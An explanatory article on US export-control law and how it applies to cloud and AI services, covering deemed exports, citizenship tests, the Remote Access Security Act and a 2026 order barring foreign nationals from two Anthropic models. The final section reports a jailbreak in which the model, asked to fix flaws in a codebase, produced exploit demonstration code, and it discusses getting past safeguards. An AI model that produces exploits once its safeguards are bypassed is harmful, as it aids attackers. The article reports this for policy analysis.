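# Tracking export-control licences and end-user citizenship in cloud and AI services

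## What does export-control law ask a company to know about its customers?

Export controls are laws that restrict what people and companies may send to other countries, for reasons of national security or foreign policy. They cover weapons and a much larger range of commercial products that also have military uses, such as lasers, machine tools, encryption software and computer chips. In the United States, the main rules for these commercial products are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

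The law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) that the definition of an export was written for physical shipments. Someone who ships a machine tool has a delivery address and usually a good idea of who will run the machine, while a cloud company may know a customer only by an email address and a payment card. In 2026 the US government twice placed controls on such companies that depend on who their customers are. In June it required a licence before any foreign national could use two models from the AI company Anthropic, and in November it issued a rule on data centres that rent advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

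### Exports, licences and exceptions

The EAR apply to "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a chip design or a manufacturing recipe. All items in the United States are subject to the EAR, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The EAR also cover US-origin items anywhere in the world and some foreign-made items that contain or derive from US technology. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, and most of the work is finding out whether it needs one.

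An export is usually a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export moves an item from one foreign country to another, as when a Malaysian company sells a US-made server to a buyer in Vietnam. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. A chip can therefore need a new licence if the data centre starts using it for something else, even if the chip stays where it is.

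Whether any of these movements needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. BIS publishes a control list that gives sensitive items a classification number, and that number and the destination are enough to decide many cases. For example, an advanced AI chip needs a licence to go to Shanghai but generally not to London. The buyer can also affect whether a licence is needed. Even an item that is not on the control list may need one if it is going to an organisation on the Entity List (BIS's list of restricted organisations) or to a Chinese military-intelligence agency.

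A transaction can lawfully go ahead in three ways. It may need no licence. It may fit a licence exception, a standing permission in the regulations that a company can use without applying if it meets the stated conditions. Otherwise, the company applies to BIS for a licence. In the EAR, "licence" means only a permission issued by BIS, so a company that relies on an exception does not hold a licence and instead needs records showing that it met the conditions.

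The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. A freight forwarder or other intermediary is not an end user, but the purchaser may be. Similarly, the account holder of an online service may not be the person using it.

### Deemed exports and foreign persons

An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a visiting engineer from abroad, the EAR treat this as a deemed export, which is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Release means letting the person inspect something that reveals the technology or source code, or passing it on in speech or writing. The definition covers source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. Whether letting a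 customer use a model over the internet counts as releasing it is a separate and disputed question.

"Foreign person" has an exact meaning that differs from everyday speech. A human being is a foreign person unless he or she is

- a US citizen,
- a lawful permanent resident, that is, the holder of a green card, or
- a protected individual under a named provision of US immigration law, which covers refugees and people with asylum.

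Tourists, students, diplomats and visiting researchers are all foreign persons, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The EAR use "foreign national" as a synonym, which can lead to mistakes because most people would call a Chinese citizen with a green card a foreign national, but the EAR do not.

The definition also covers organisations. A company is a foreign person if it is neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there, so the Delaware subsidiary of a Beijing company is not a foreign person, although its parent is.

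Once a company knows that it is dealing with a foreign person, it has to determine which country the deemed export goes to. Under the EAR, this is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The company needs a licence to release technology to the person if it would need one to send the same technology to that country. For people with ties to several countries, the general policy in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* is to use the status they obtained last. Someone born in China who later became a permanent resident of Canada is therefore treated as Canadian.

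The State Department's rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are stricter. Under ITAR, releasing technical data to a person counts as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, sets this test beside the one in the EAR. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* adds that the State Department also considers country of birth, which the regulation does not mention. In practice, a company needs to know one country and roughly the order in which the person acquired each status to comply with the EAR, and a fuller personal history to comply with ITAR, so a form with a single box for "nationality" is not enough for either.

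The same rule applies abroad, where such a transfer is called a deemed re-export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* gives the example of a firm in country A that receives controlled US technology and employs someone from country B. The firm must obtain any licence it would need to transfer the technology to country B. The EAR relax this rule for permanent employees of a foreign firm that is authorised to have the technology. One option is for the firm to screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China and Russia. Such contacts include regular travel there, a home there, or a salary from there. The firm must keep the screening records for five years or for as long as the person works there, whichever is longer. The EAR explicitly state that nationality alone does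 not prohibit access, so this option relies on a record of the employee's conduct and connections instead of citizenship.

### Knowledge and red flags

Some export-control requirements depend only on what the item is and where it goes, while others apply only if the company has "knowledge" of a fact, such as that a chip is destined for a certain kind of data centre. Under the EAR, knowledge includes not only certainty but also awareness of a high probability that the fact is true. Officials may infer that awareness from evidence that a company consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided them.

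*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains how to behave under this standard. It contains no general duty to verify who customers are, although its name recalls banking. A company may take a customer's statements at face value and repeat them in its own filings, unless a red flag appears or the EAR expressly requires more. A red flag is a circumstance that should make a reasonable seller suspicious. Examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who will not discuss the end use, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

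A company that sees a red flag has to inquire and judge whether the answer explains it. If so, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the company should drop the transaction or submit the facts to BIS and wait. What one employee knows can count as the firm's knowledge. The guidance also warns against "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability and usually makes the penalty worse.

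This guidance suits a seller who handles a modest number of orders and talks to the buyers. An online service with automatic sign-up has few such conversations, so there are few occasions for a red flag to arise, and the guidance gives it little reason to collect facts that nobody has volunteered. The one red flag written specifically for cloud providers, which concerned help with training large AI models for foreign companies, came in with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The guidance allows for express requirements to investigate customers, and the rescinding rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on theirs, including on who owns or controls them.

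### Letters to a single company

Most of these requirements are in public regulations that a company can read in advance. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, notifying it that it now needs a licence for a named item, use or recipient. At least nine provisions of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) allow this. Section 744.22(b), for example, lets BIS inform a company "individually by specific notice" that certain transactions carry an unacceptable risk of ending up in military-intelligence use in listed countries.

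The letters are private. The law firm Miller & Chevalier says that a deputy assistant secretary or a designee sends them, and that BIS is using them more often. Once a letter arrives, the recipient needs permission for sales that didn't require it the day before, and the requirement also covers shipments already in transit. A competitor without a letter can keep selling the same product. The process can also be very quick. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS told Congress in July 2026 that other agencies had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and had not needed to.

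In May 2025, BIS sent letters of the usual kind to makers of chip-design software. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2025), one letter required a licence for two classes of software and technology whenever a party to the transaction was located in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. The recipient immediately had to sort its customers by location and military connection, even if it had never recorded either. By early July, BIS had withdrawn the restrictions, again with immediate effect, and two of the companies, Cadence and Synopsys, were restoring access (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The June 2026 letter to Anthropic went much further, covering every foreign person in the world. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) calls that scope unprecedented.

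### Four facts and four people

A company that wants to comply with all this may have to track four different facts.

Location is where the item goes or where the user is. It can change within hours, and it doesn't reliably show which passport someone holds. Citizenship, in the EAR's sense, means whether someone is a foreign person and, if so, which country that person counts as belonging to.

Headquarters and ownership are facts about the customer company, not the individual user. A headquarters test depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its head office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has applied such a test to advanced chips since 2023, and in May 2026 it confirmed that the requirement covers Chinese firms' subsidiaries everywhere outside the United States, as Quartz (2026) reported. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose, as the law firm Morrison Foerster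 notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Ownership is a separate matter, because a company can have its head office in one country and its shareholders in another. A rule that would extend the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies has been on hold since November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027.

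Licence status applies to a transaction. It covers whether a use needs a licence and, if so, which licence or exception covers it, on what conditions and until when. Outsiders cannot look it up, because the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps information about licence applications confidential unless senior officials approve its release. A supplier therefore has to rely on its own licence or on what the customer shows it.

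Four examples show how these facts can vary independently. Two are Chinese citizens who work in California for a US company, one with a green card and one on a work visa. The third is a dual Canadian-Iranian citizen who works for a Canadian company in Toronto. The fourth is an American in Singapore who works for the local subsidiary of a Beijing company. A US supplier wants to share controlled technology with each of them and to sell advanced chips to their employers. The table has no column for licence status because the supplier must work that out from the other entries.

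| Person | Location | Citizenship (EAR) | Citizenship (ITAR) | Headquarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese citizen, green card, California | No export | Not a foreign person | Not a foreign person | Not triggered |
| Chinese citizen, work visa, California | No export by shipment | Deemed export to China | China, plus any other citizenship past or present | Not triggered |
| Canadian-Iranian citizen, Toronto | Export to Canada | Whichever status is more recent | Both Canada and Iran | Not triggered |
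| American, Singapore | Export to Singapore | Not a foreign person | Not a foreign person | Triggered: parent in Beijing |

A supplier that checks only passports would apply the wrong rule to one of two colleagues who are Chinese citizens if only one has a green card. In the United States, the supplier can share technology with the green-card holder as freely as with any American, but sending it to her while she is visiting Shanghai would be an ordinary export to China. Sharing it with her colleague requires a licence whenever exporting it to China would.

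For an employee in Toronto with Iranian and Canadian citizenship, the EAR go by the most recent one. If he emigrated from Iran and then became a Canadian citizen, the EAR treat him as Canadian, and his employer can share with him whatever it may lawfully receive. If he became an Iranian citizen later, the release is a deemed re-export to Iran. If he acquired both citizenships at birth, neither is clearly the most recent, and the general policy does not settle the case. The order makes no difference under ITAR, because *22 C.F.R. § 120.51* treats a release outside the United States as a re-export to all of a person's countries.

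The American in Singapore passes every citizenship test, but exporting advanced chips to the subsidiary that employs him still requires a licence because its ultimate parent is in Beijing. Since 19 November 2026, a licence has also been required because Singapore is one of five countries that BIS identified as having a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US head office or a US ultimate parent are exempt from the Singapore requirement if the exporter files certain reports, but an employee's nationality does not affect the exemption. If the Beijing group bought the same chips for an office in California, the headquarters requirement for chip exports would not apply because the chips would not leave the United States.

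## Is using a chip or an AI model over the internet an export?

A customer who rents a chip over the internet sends data and instructions to a data centre and receives results, while the chip stays where it is. From 2009, BIS held that a company selling this service does not export anything. US cloud providers therefore had little reason under the EAR to record their customers' nationality. BIS has since narrowed that view for advanced chips. It is still unclear what, if anything, a company exports when a foreign user asks its AI model a question.

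### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

BIS explained its view in three advisory opinions, letters that answer questions about a particular set of facts. The applicant for the 2009 opinion described services that let customers store data or run programs across many connected computers. The software customers had to download was generally open source, and the provider could not see what they were running.

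The Bureau of Industry and Security has said that providing computing capacity is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. But sending controlled software to the customer would be an export, and the EAR would also cover non-public manuals, instructions or consulting on how to use the service.

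The applicant also asked about results, for example when a customer abroad runs a simulation and downloads output that contains controlled technology. Under the EAR, the exporter is a person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control sending the item. That authority belongs to a "principal party in interest", a party that gets the main benefit of the transaction. BIS reasoned that the customer benefits from exporting the results, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent.

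A 2023 analysis by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, summarizes this as BIS treating the customer as the exporter. That is accurate for a customer in the United States who sends results abroad. But BIS wrote that a customer abroad cannot be the exporter, because an exporter has to be in the United States, so under the opinion a transaction with a customer abroad has no exporter.

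Finally, the applicant asked whether a provider must ask about nationality, and BIS said no, because the service was outside the EAR. Licence Exception APP, however, did depend on nationality at the time. It let companies export powerful computers on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, either in person or remotely. The applicant argued that a cloud assigns work to whichever machines are free, so nobody can tell which user is on which machine. BIS accepted this and said that the condition did not apply where a provider cannot distinguish access to individual systems, though it still applied to any single computer whose users the provider could identify.

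The 2011 opinion concerned a cloud provider's foreign employees, such as network administrators, who could see controlled technology stored by customers. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS concluded that the provider does not need deemed export licences for these employees because it is not the exporter of what its customers store. Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed export, even if the person giving access is not an exporter in the ordinary sense. His reading of the term seems right to me, but BIS's answer was the one providers could rely on. Burns also noted that BIS had not addressed the customer's liability for putting controlled data where foreign staff could read it.

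By 2014, companies were selling finished programs that customers used in the cloud without downloading them, a model now called software as a service (SaaS). BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considered whether foreign governments could use certain encryption software this way without a licence, even though exporting the software to them might require one. BIS held that they could, because no software is exported when a user sends data to the server and receives processed data back.

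Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that a foreign user uses a cloud program just as if it were on his own hard drive. But the opinion was very convenient for the industry. Latham & Watkins credit it with letting SaaS grow rapidly without companies having to treat each customer interaction as a possible export. DeButts (2014) thought it completed the explanation of how such companies could serve foreign customers without export authorisation. But BIS had left one gap by adding that "there may be export of technology in this context". This gap matters more for AI models, which can produce technical information that the user did not have.

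All three opinions concerned providers, but in 2016 BIS added a rule for customers who store controlled technology in the cloud. Sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if the customer encrypts it end to end to a set standard and does not intentionally store it in a Country Group D:5 country. An export happens only when the customer gives a password, decryption key or similar information to someone outside the United States or to a foreign person inside it. So the customer, not the company that runs the servers, has to know who receives the keys.

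### Rules that still applied to cloud providers

A service that falls outside the EAR's rules on items can still be covered by their rules on people. Section 744.6 restricts what "US persons" may do, wherever the items come from. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, US companies, and anyone located in the United States. In the 2009 opinion, BIS warned that US persons need a licence for a service they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

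Even this rule did not lead to nationality checks. BIS said that a provider that knows a user will be involved in certain missile activities should consider where the user is. But the rule covers activities in or by a listed country, so it does not apply to people merely because they are citizens of that country. BIS also reminded providers that they might need a licence under Treasury Department sanctions to serve certain places or people. A US provider could therefore have good reasons to screen for location and for sanctioned customers without recording anyone's citizenship.

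CSET concluded in 2023 that the rules on US persons were the only way to control cloud services under the EAR at the time. It saw two weaknesses in them. Separately established foreign subsidiaries of US companies are not US persons, so a provider could avoid the rules by keeping Americans off its China sales team. The rules also depended on what a provider knew about its customers, but providers were not required to collect that information. A provider would be liable only if BIS later found that it had known whom it was serving.

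BIS changed its approach to AI training on 13 May 2025. It presented BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. The statement lists three activities that may need a licence:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider or anyone else, knowing that the recipient will use them to train AI models for companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau
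- changing the use of chips that a foreign provider already has, knowing that they will train models for such companies, which BIS treats as an in-country transfer
- providing support or services as a US person, knowing that this may assist such training.

A licence is needed only if there is also knowledge that the model will serve a military-intelligence purpose or user, or one connected with weapons of mass destruction. Under this statement, a provider that trains a shopping-recommendation model for a retailer would not need a licence merely because the retailer has its head office in Beijing. BIS defined training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while optimising it. The three activities do not include running a finished model.

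BIS does not say in the statement that renting out a chip is an export. The licence requirement applies to the export or new use of the chip, or to the help a US person gives. This let BIS restrict some rentals without withdrawing what it said about cloud services in 2009. BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had not violated the EAR.

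To comply, a provider needs to know where its customer is headquartered and what the model is for, and the citizenship of the engineers who log in affects neither. The November 2026 rule on data centres, which Morrison Foerster describe as an end-use control on advanced computing items, also depends on where the customer is headquartered.

### Three theories of what an AI company exports

These chip rules do not settle whether using an AI model is an export. In June 2026, BIS barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models by private letter, so outsiders had to guess at its legal theory. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein considered whether the export might be the model's weights, its outputs, or access to the running model.

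A model's **weights** are the billions of numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because they are an identifiable item that one party can send to another. There is also a precedent in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created a control-list entry for model weights, 4E091 (mentioned in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded this rule immediately on retaking office, but Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) dates the announcement to 13 May 2025.

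Ordinary users never receive the weights. They send text to the company's servers and get text back. A control on weights would instead affect employees who are foreign persons and have access to the files, so the company would have to check the citizenship of its staff, not its customers. Rozenshtein warns that this could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government.

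A possible reply is that users can copy a model without taking its weights. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group might do this with one of Anthropic's models. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said that nobody had raised the issue with it. But distillation produces new weights rather than a copy of the old ones, so I think it is a reason for wanting to restrict access but a weak argument that a user who asks questions has received the weights.

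**Outputs.** If a model gives a foreign user instructions for making or operating a controlled cyberattack tool, the answer may itself be controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks such outputs arguably meet the EAR's definition of technology, which is information needed to develop or use a controlled item. BIS's 2014 remark about a possible export of technology supports this reading.

BIS said in its 2009 opinion that a provider is not the exporter when a user exports data resulting from the computation. An AI company could argue in its defence that its users are in the same position. But the provider in that opinion supplied only computing capacity, and the customer brought the data. An AI company has trained the model that produces the information, so its service looks more like the non-public technical assistance that BIS said would be subject to the EAR. As far as I can tell, no BIS opinion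 decides between these readings.

Even if the outputs theory is correct, most chatbot answers are not controlled technology. The company would need to identify the ones that are and, unless it could reliably block them for everyone, determine which country each counts as going to. That depends first on location for a user abroad, and on the deemed export rule for a user in the United States.

On the **access** theory, letting a foreign person use the model is an export whatever the person asks. Of the three theories, only this one directly matches an order to exclude all foreign nationals, but it has the least support in BIS's past practice. Rozenshtein says it is "far from clear" that remote use is an export, given how the government has treated SaaS. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that BIS has not broadly regulated mere remote access to what an item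 can do.

The government could still defend a ban on all access as a precaution. If users can get around the filters meant to stop dangerous answers, the company can't know in advance which conversation will release controlled technology. Rozenshtein expects Commerce would have to argue something like this, which would make the case depend on how well the filters work. This defence relies on the outputs theory, since it treats access as dangerous because of what the model might output.

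Hoefer, who works in government relations, is more concerned with how BIS decides that a model is dangerous enough to control. BIS could control only models that add to what adversaries can already do with other models, or it could control any model with a sensitive capability, even if similar models are widely available. The argument against the broader approach is that it would hurt US companies while denying adversaries very little. The argument for it is that a capability can't be taken back once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. Hoefer considers the broader approach much easier to administer and expects agencies to gradually adopt it for that reason.

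### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, that would add "remote access" to the activities that the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The version that the House of Representatives passed defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item through a network connection from somewhere other than where the item is. The item must be subject to US jurisdiction under the Export Control Reform Act, and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

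The foreign person can be inside the United States. A student from India who is in Boston and uses a server in Virginia is not in the same place as the server, so the definition could cover her, though it would not cover a classmate with a green card. A provider would then have to know each user's citizenship and immigration status, which an IP address doesn't show.

The definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". This could matter a lot to companies that do not check who their users are, because negligence is a lower bar than the knowledge standard in BIS's 2025 statement. But the bill's wording describes access by the foreign person, so it is unclear when a provider's carelessness would count. The bill keeps the existing standard of intent for criminal liability.

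Nobody would need a licence under the Act until BIS specified in regulations which items, users and uses required one. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but would not need their approval.

A different version, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), began in the Senate that December and is much narrower.

| | House version | Senate version |
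| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose access | Any foreign person | A "foreign person of concern" |
| Where the user is | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Items | Any item subject to US jurisdiction under the export-control statute | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Service | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service only |
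| Risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | After ten years |

In the Senate version, persons of concern include the governments of certain countries, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there, and people subject to those governments' jurisdiction. Providers would therefore have to look mainly at headquarters and ownership, although it is unclear whether a Chinese citizen living in Paris would count as subject to China's jurisdiction. The two versions also cover different services, which matters for AI companies. Someone who uses a chatbot is not renting infrastructure, so the Senate version would generally not cover the kind of access that BIS restricted in June 2026, while the House version could.

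Some supporters have described the bill as narrower or stricter than its text. In the House debate (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner said the bill concerned "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That is the Senate's language, and the text before the House applied to foreign persons in general. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, listed both versions in a coalition letter asking Congress to make US providers adopt know-your-customer controls, but neither version requires them. BIS might add such a requirement by regulation.

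Supporters also disagree about how much power BIS already has. Senator David McCormick said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models on advanced chips remotely (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). In the House debate, Representative Gabe Amo said more cautiously that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. Amo's statement has proved more accurate, since BIS issued its November 2026 rule without the Act by attaching conditions to the chips. That method is harder to apply to an AI model running on servers in the United States, because there may be no exported chip to attach a condition to. The Act would give the government a much firmer basis for controlling ordinary use of such models than any of the three theories.

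The House passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The current bill cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee 51 to 0 and the full House 369 to 22 in January 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, a legislative tracker, still listed it in August. In June, FDD Action's coalition asked Congress to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which would avoid a separate Senate vote. If the Act does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the Act could significantly disrupt compliance at cloud companies, which have assumed for nearly twenty years that providing computing power is not an export.

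### The EU, the UK and China

The general export rules of the European Union and the United Kingdom depend on where technology is sent, not on the recipient's nationality. A company in Munich that emails a controlled chip design to a German colleague in Shanghai has exported it, but one that shows the design to a Chinese colleague in the same office generally has not. Sanctions and rules on weapons-related assistance can make the recipient's identity matter, but a European company has less reason than an American one to record citizenship for export control alone. It may need to do so if it holds US-origin technology, because the EAR's rule on deemed re-exports applies in Europe too.

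The registration duty in China's Announcement No. 48 of October 2026 is already in force, but the announcement's list is still a draft and does not yet bind anyone.

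## What happened when a company was told to exclude every foreign national from its models?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new AI model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either version. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department dropped the requirement on 30 June in return for promises about safety, and none of the published terms involved checking users' citizenship.

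### The letter of 12 June

The department acted after Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, reported a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Most of what outsiders know about the next few hours comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing such sources, that Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. An official said the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe.

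Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, more than four hours after the call, and it took effect immediately, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, nonetheless treats those 90 minutes as the time allowed for complying with the letter.

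Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes its main sentence. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting, re-exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Formally, Anthropic only had to ask permission, but the requirement worked as an immediate ban because the company had no licence and at least tens of millions of people were already using its products.

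The sentence tests both location and nationality, although Anthropic's statement mentions only nationality. If using a model counts as exporting it, an American on holiday in Paris needed a licence because of her location, and a French student in Boston needed one because of his citizenship. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* confirms that the letter relied on the EAR's definition of a foreign person, so a green card would have exempted the student. To comply precisely, Anthropic therefore had to know each user's location, citizenship and immigration status.

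Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which covers is-informed letters about military-intelligence use in listed countries, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the interim-control power before, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Harvard Law Review's essay calls it odd that an order based on a rule about countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela covered foreigners from everywhere.

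The order extended to Anthropic's own staff. Axios reported that many foreign-born employees needed the models for their work, though not all of them would have counted as foreign persons. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed export controls because it worried about the effect on business in the United States.

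### Why Americans lost access too

Neither the letter nor the law required Anthropic to cut off American citizens in the United States. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Anthropic did not publish a list of what its account records contained. An ordinary online account has an email address and perhaps a payment card and phone number, and each connection reveals an IP address. These records give a fair idea of where someone is. Axios reported that Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries. The company could probably have closed Fable 5 to most users outside the United States fairly quickly, but the order also covered foreign nationals inside the country. The French student in Boston may have an American phone number, a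 card from a Boston bank and the same IP address as his American flatmate.

In many cases, Anthropic also had no direct relationship with the person using the model. Companies bought access for their employees, developers built the model into their own products, and some customers reached it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. McGuire pointed out that the order made the model very hard to serve even inside the United States, because somebody would have to verify the end users. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5, has employees in Canada, so Anthropic could not have determined whether a particular request was lawful just from knowing that the customer was American.

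Anthropic could have asked users to declare their citizenship. This might have been defensible under BIS's general guidance, although the company could not know whether BIS would accept it here. But it would still have had to block everyone who had not yet answered, because it knew that many of its users were foreign. Passport checks, or any other method of letting Americans back in, would also have started with a general shutdown. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

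Lack of time explains the complete shutdown on the first night better than it explains why Anthropic did not reopen Fable 5 to verified Americans before the government lifted the order. S&P Global attributes the shutdown to the difficulty of telling US and foreign users apart at scale, which would have persisted beyond the first few days. Anthropic also had reason to expect a settlement, and might not have wanted to build a citizenship check for hundreds of millions of people that it would soon abandon. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) mentions another possibility, that a complete shutdown also served a political purpose. The public record does not show how much each of these factors mattered.

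Legion sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order and said it would seek an injunction. According to Mayer Brown, Legion argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its authority under the statute.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Two news agencies that saw the letter described its reasons differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for finding the restrictions necessary. Reuters reported that he acted because officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Most likely, Lutnick named the risk that section 744.22 covers but gave no evidence for it. Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

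Unnamed officials gave other reasons. One said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*, cites media reports of concern about unauthorised Chinese access. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

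Most of these reasons do not support a nationality test very well. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and hardening government systems takes the same time whoever might attack them. The fear of foreign military intelligence supports the test better, but does not obviously justify excluding Canadians. The government could reply that Chinese agents might use accounts in friendly countries, but they might also use Americans' accounts.

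If the unnamed sources are right, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models. Export-control law gives BIS no straightforward way to order that, because it mainly governs what goes to foreign places and foreign persons. So officials may have used the nationality test because it was the legal means available to get the models offline, rather than to sort users by citizenship. This is only an inference, and the government gave a different justification in its letter.

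Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. On 12 June, it described the flaws as few, minor and previously known. On 30 June, it added that, in one case, the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. When the company tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration.

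Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

The tests are good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else someone might have got past the safeguards. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An official could therefore worry about a gap in Fable 5's safeguards even if the first output to get through it was harmless. Anthropic answered that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities,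 and that perfect resistance to narrower jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer. It warned that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

### The approved list of 26 June

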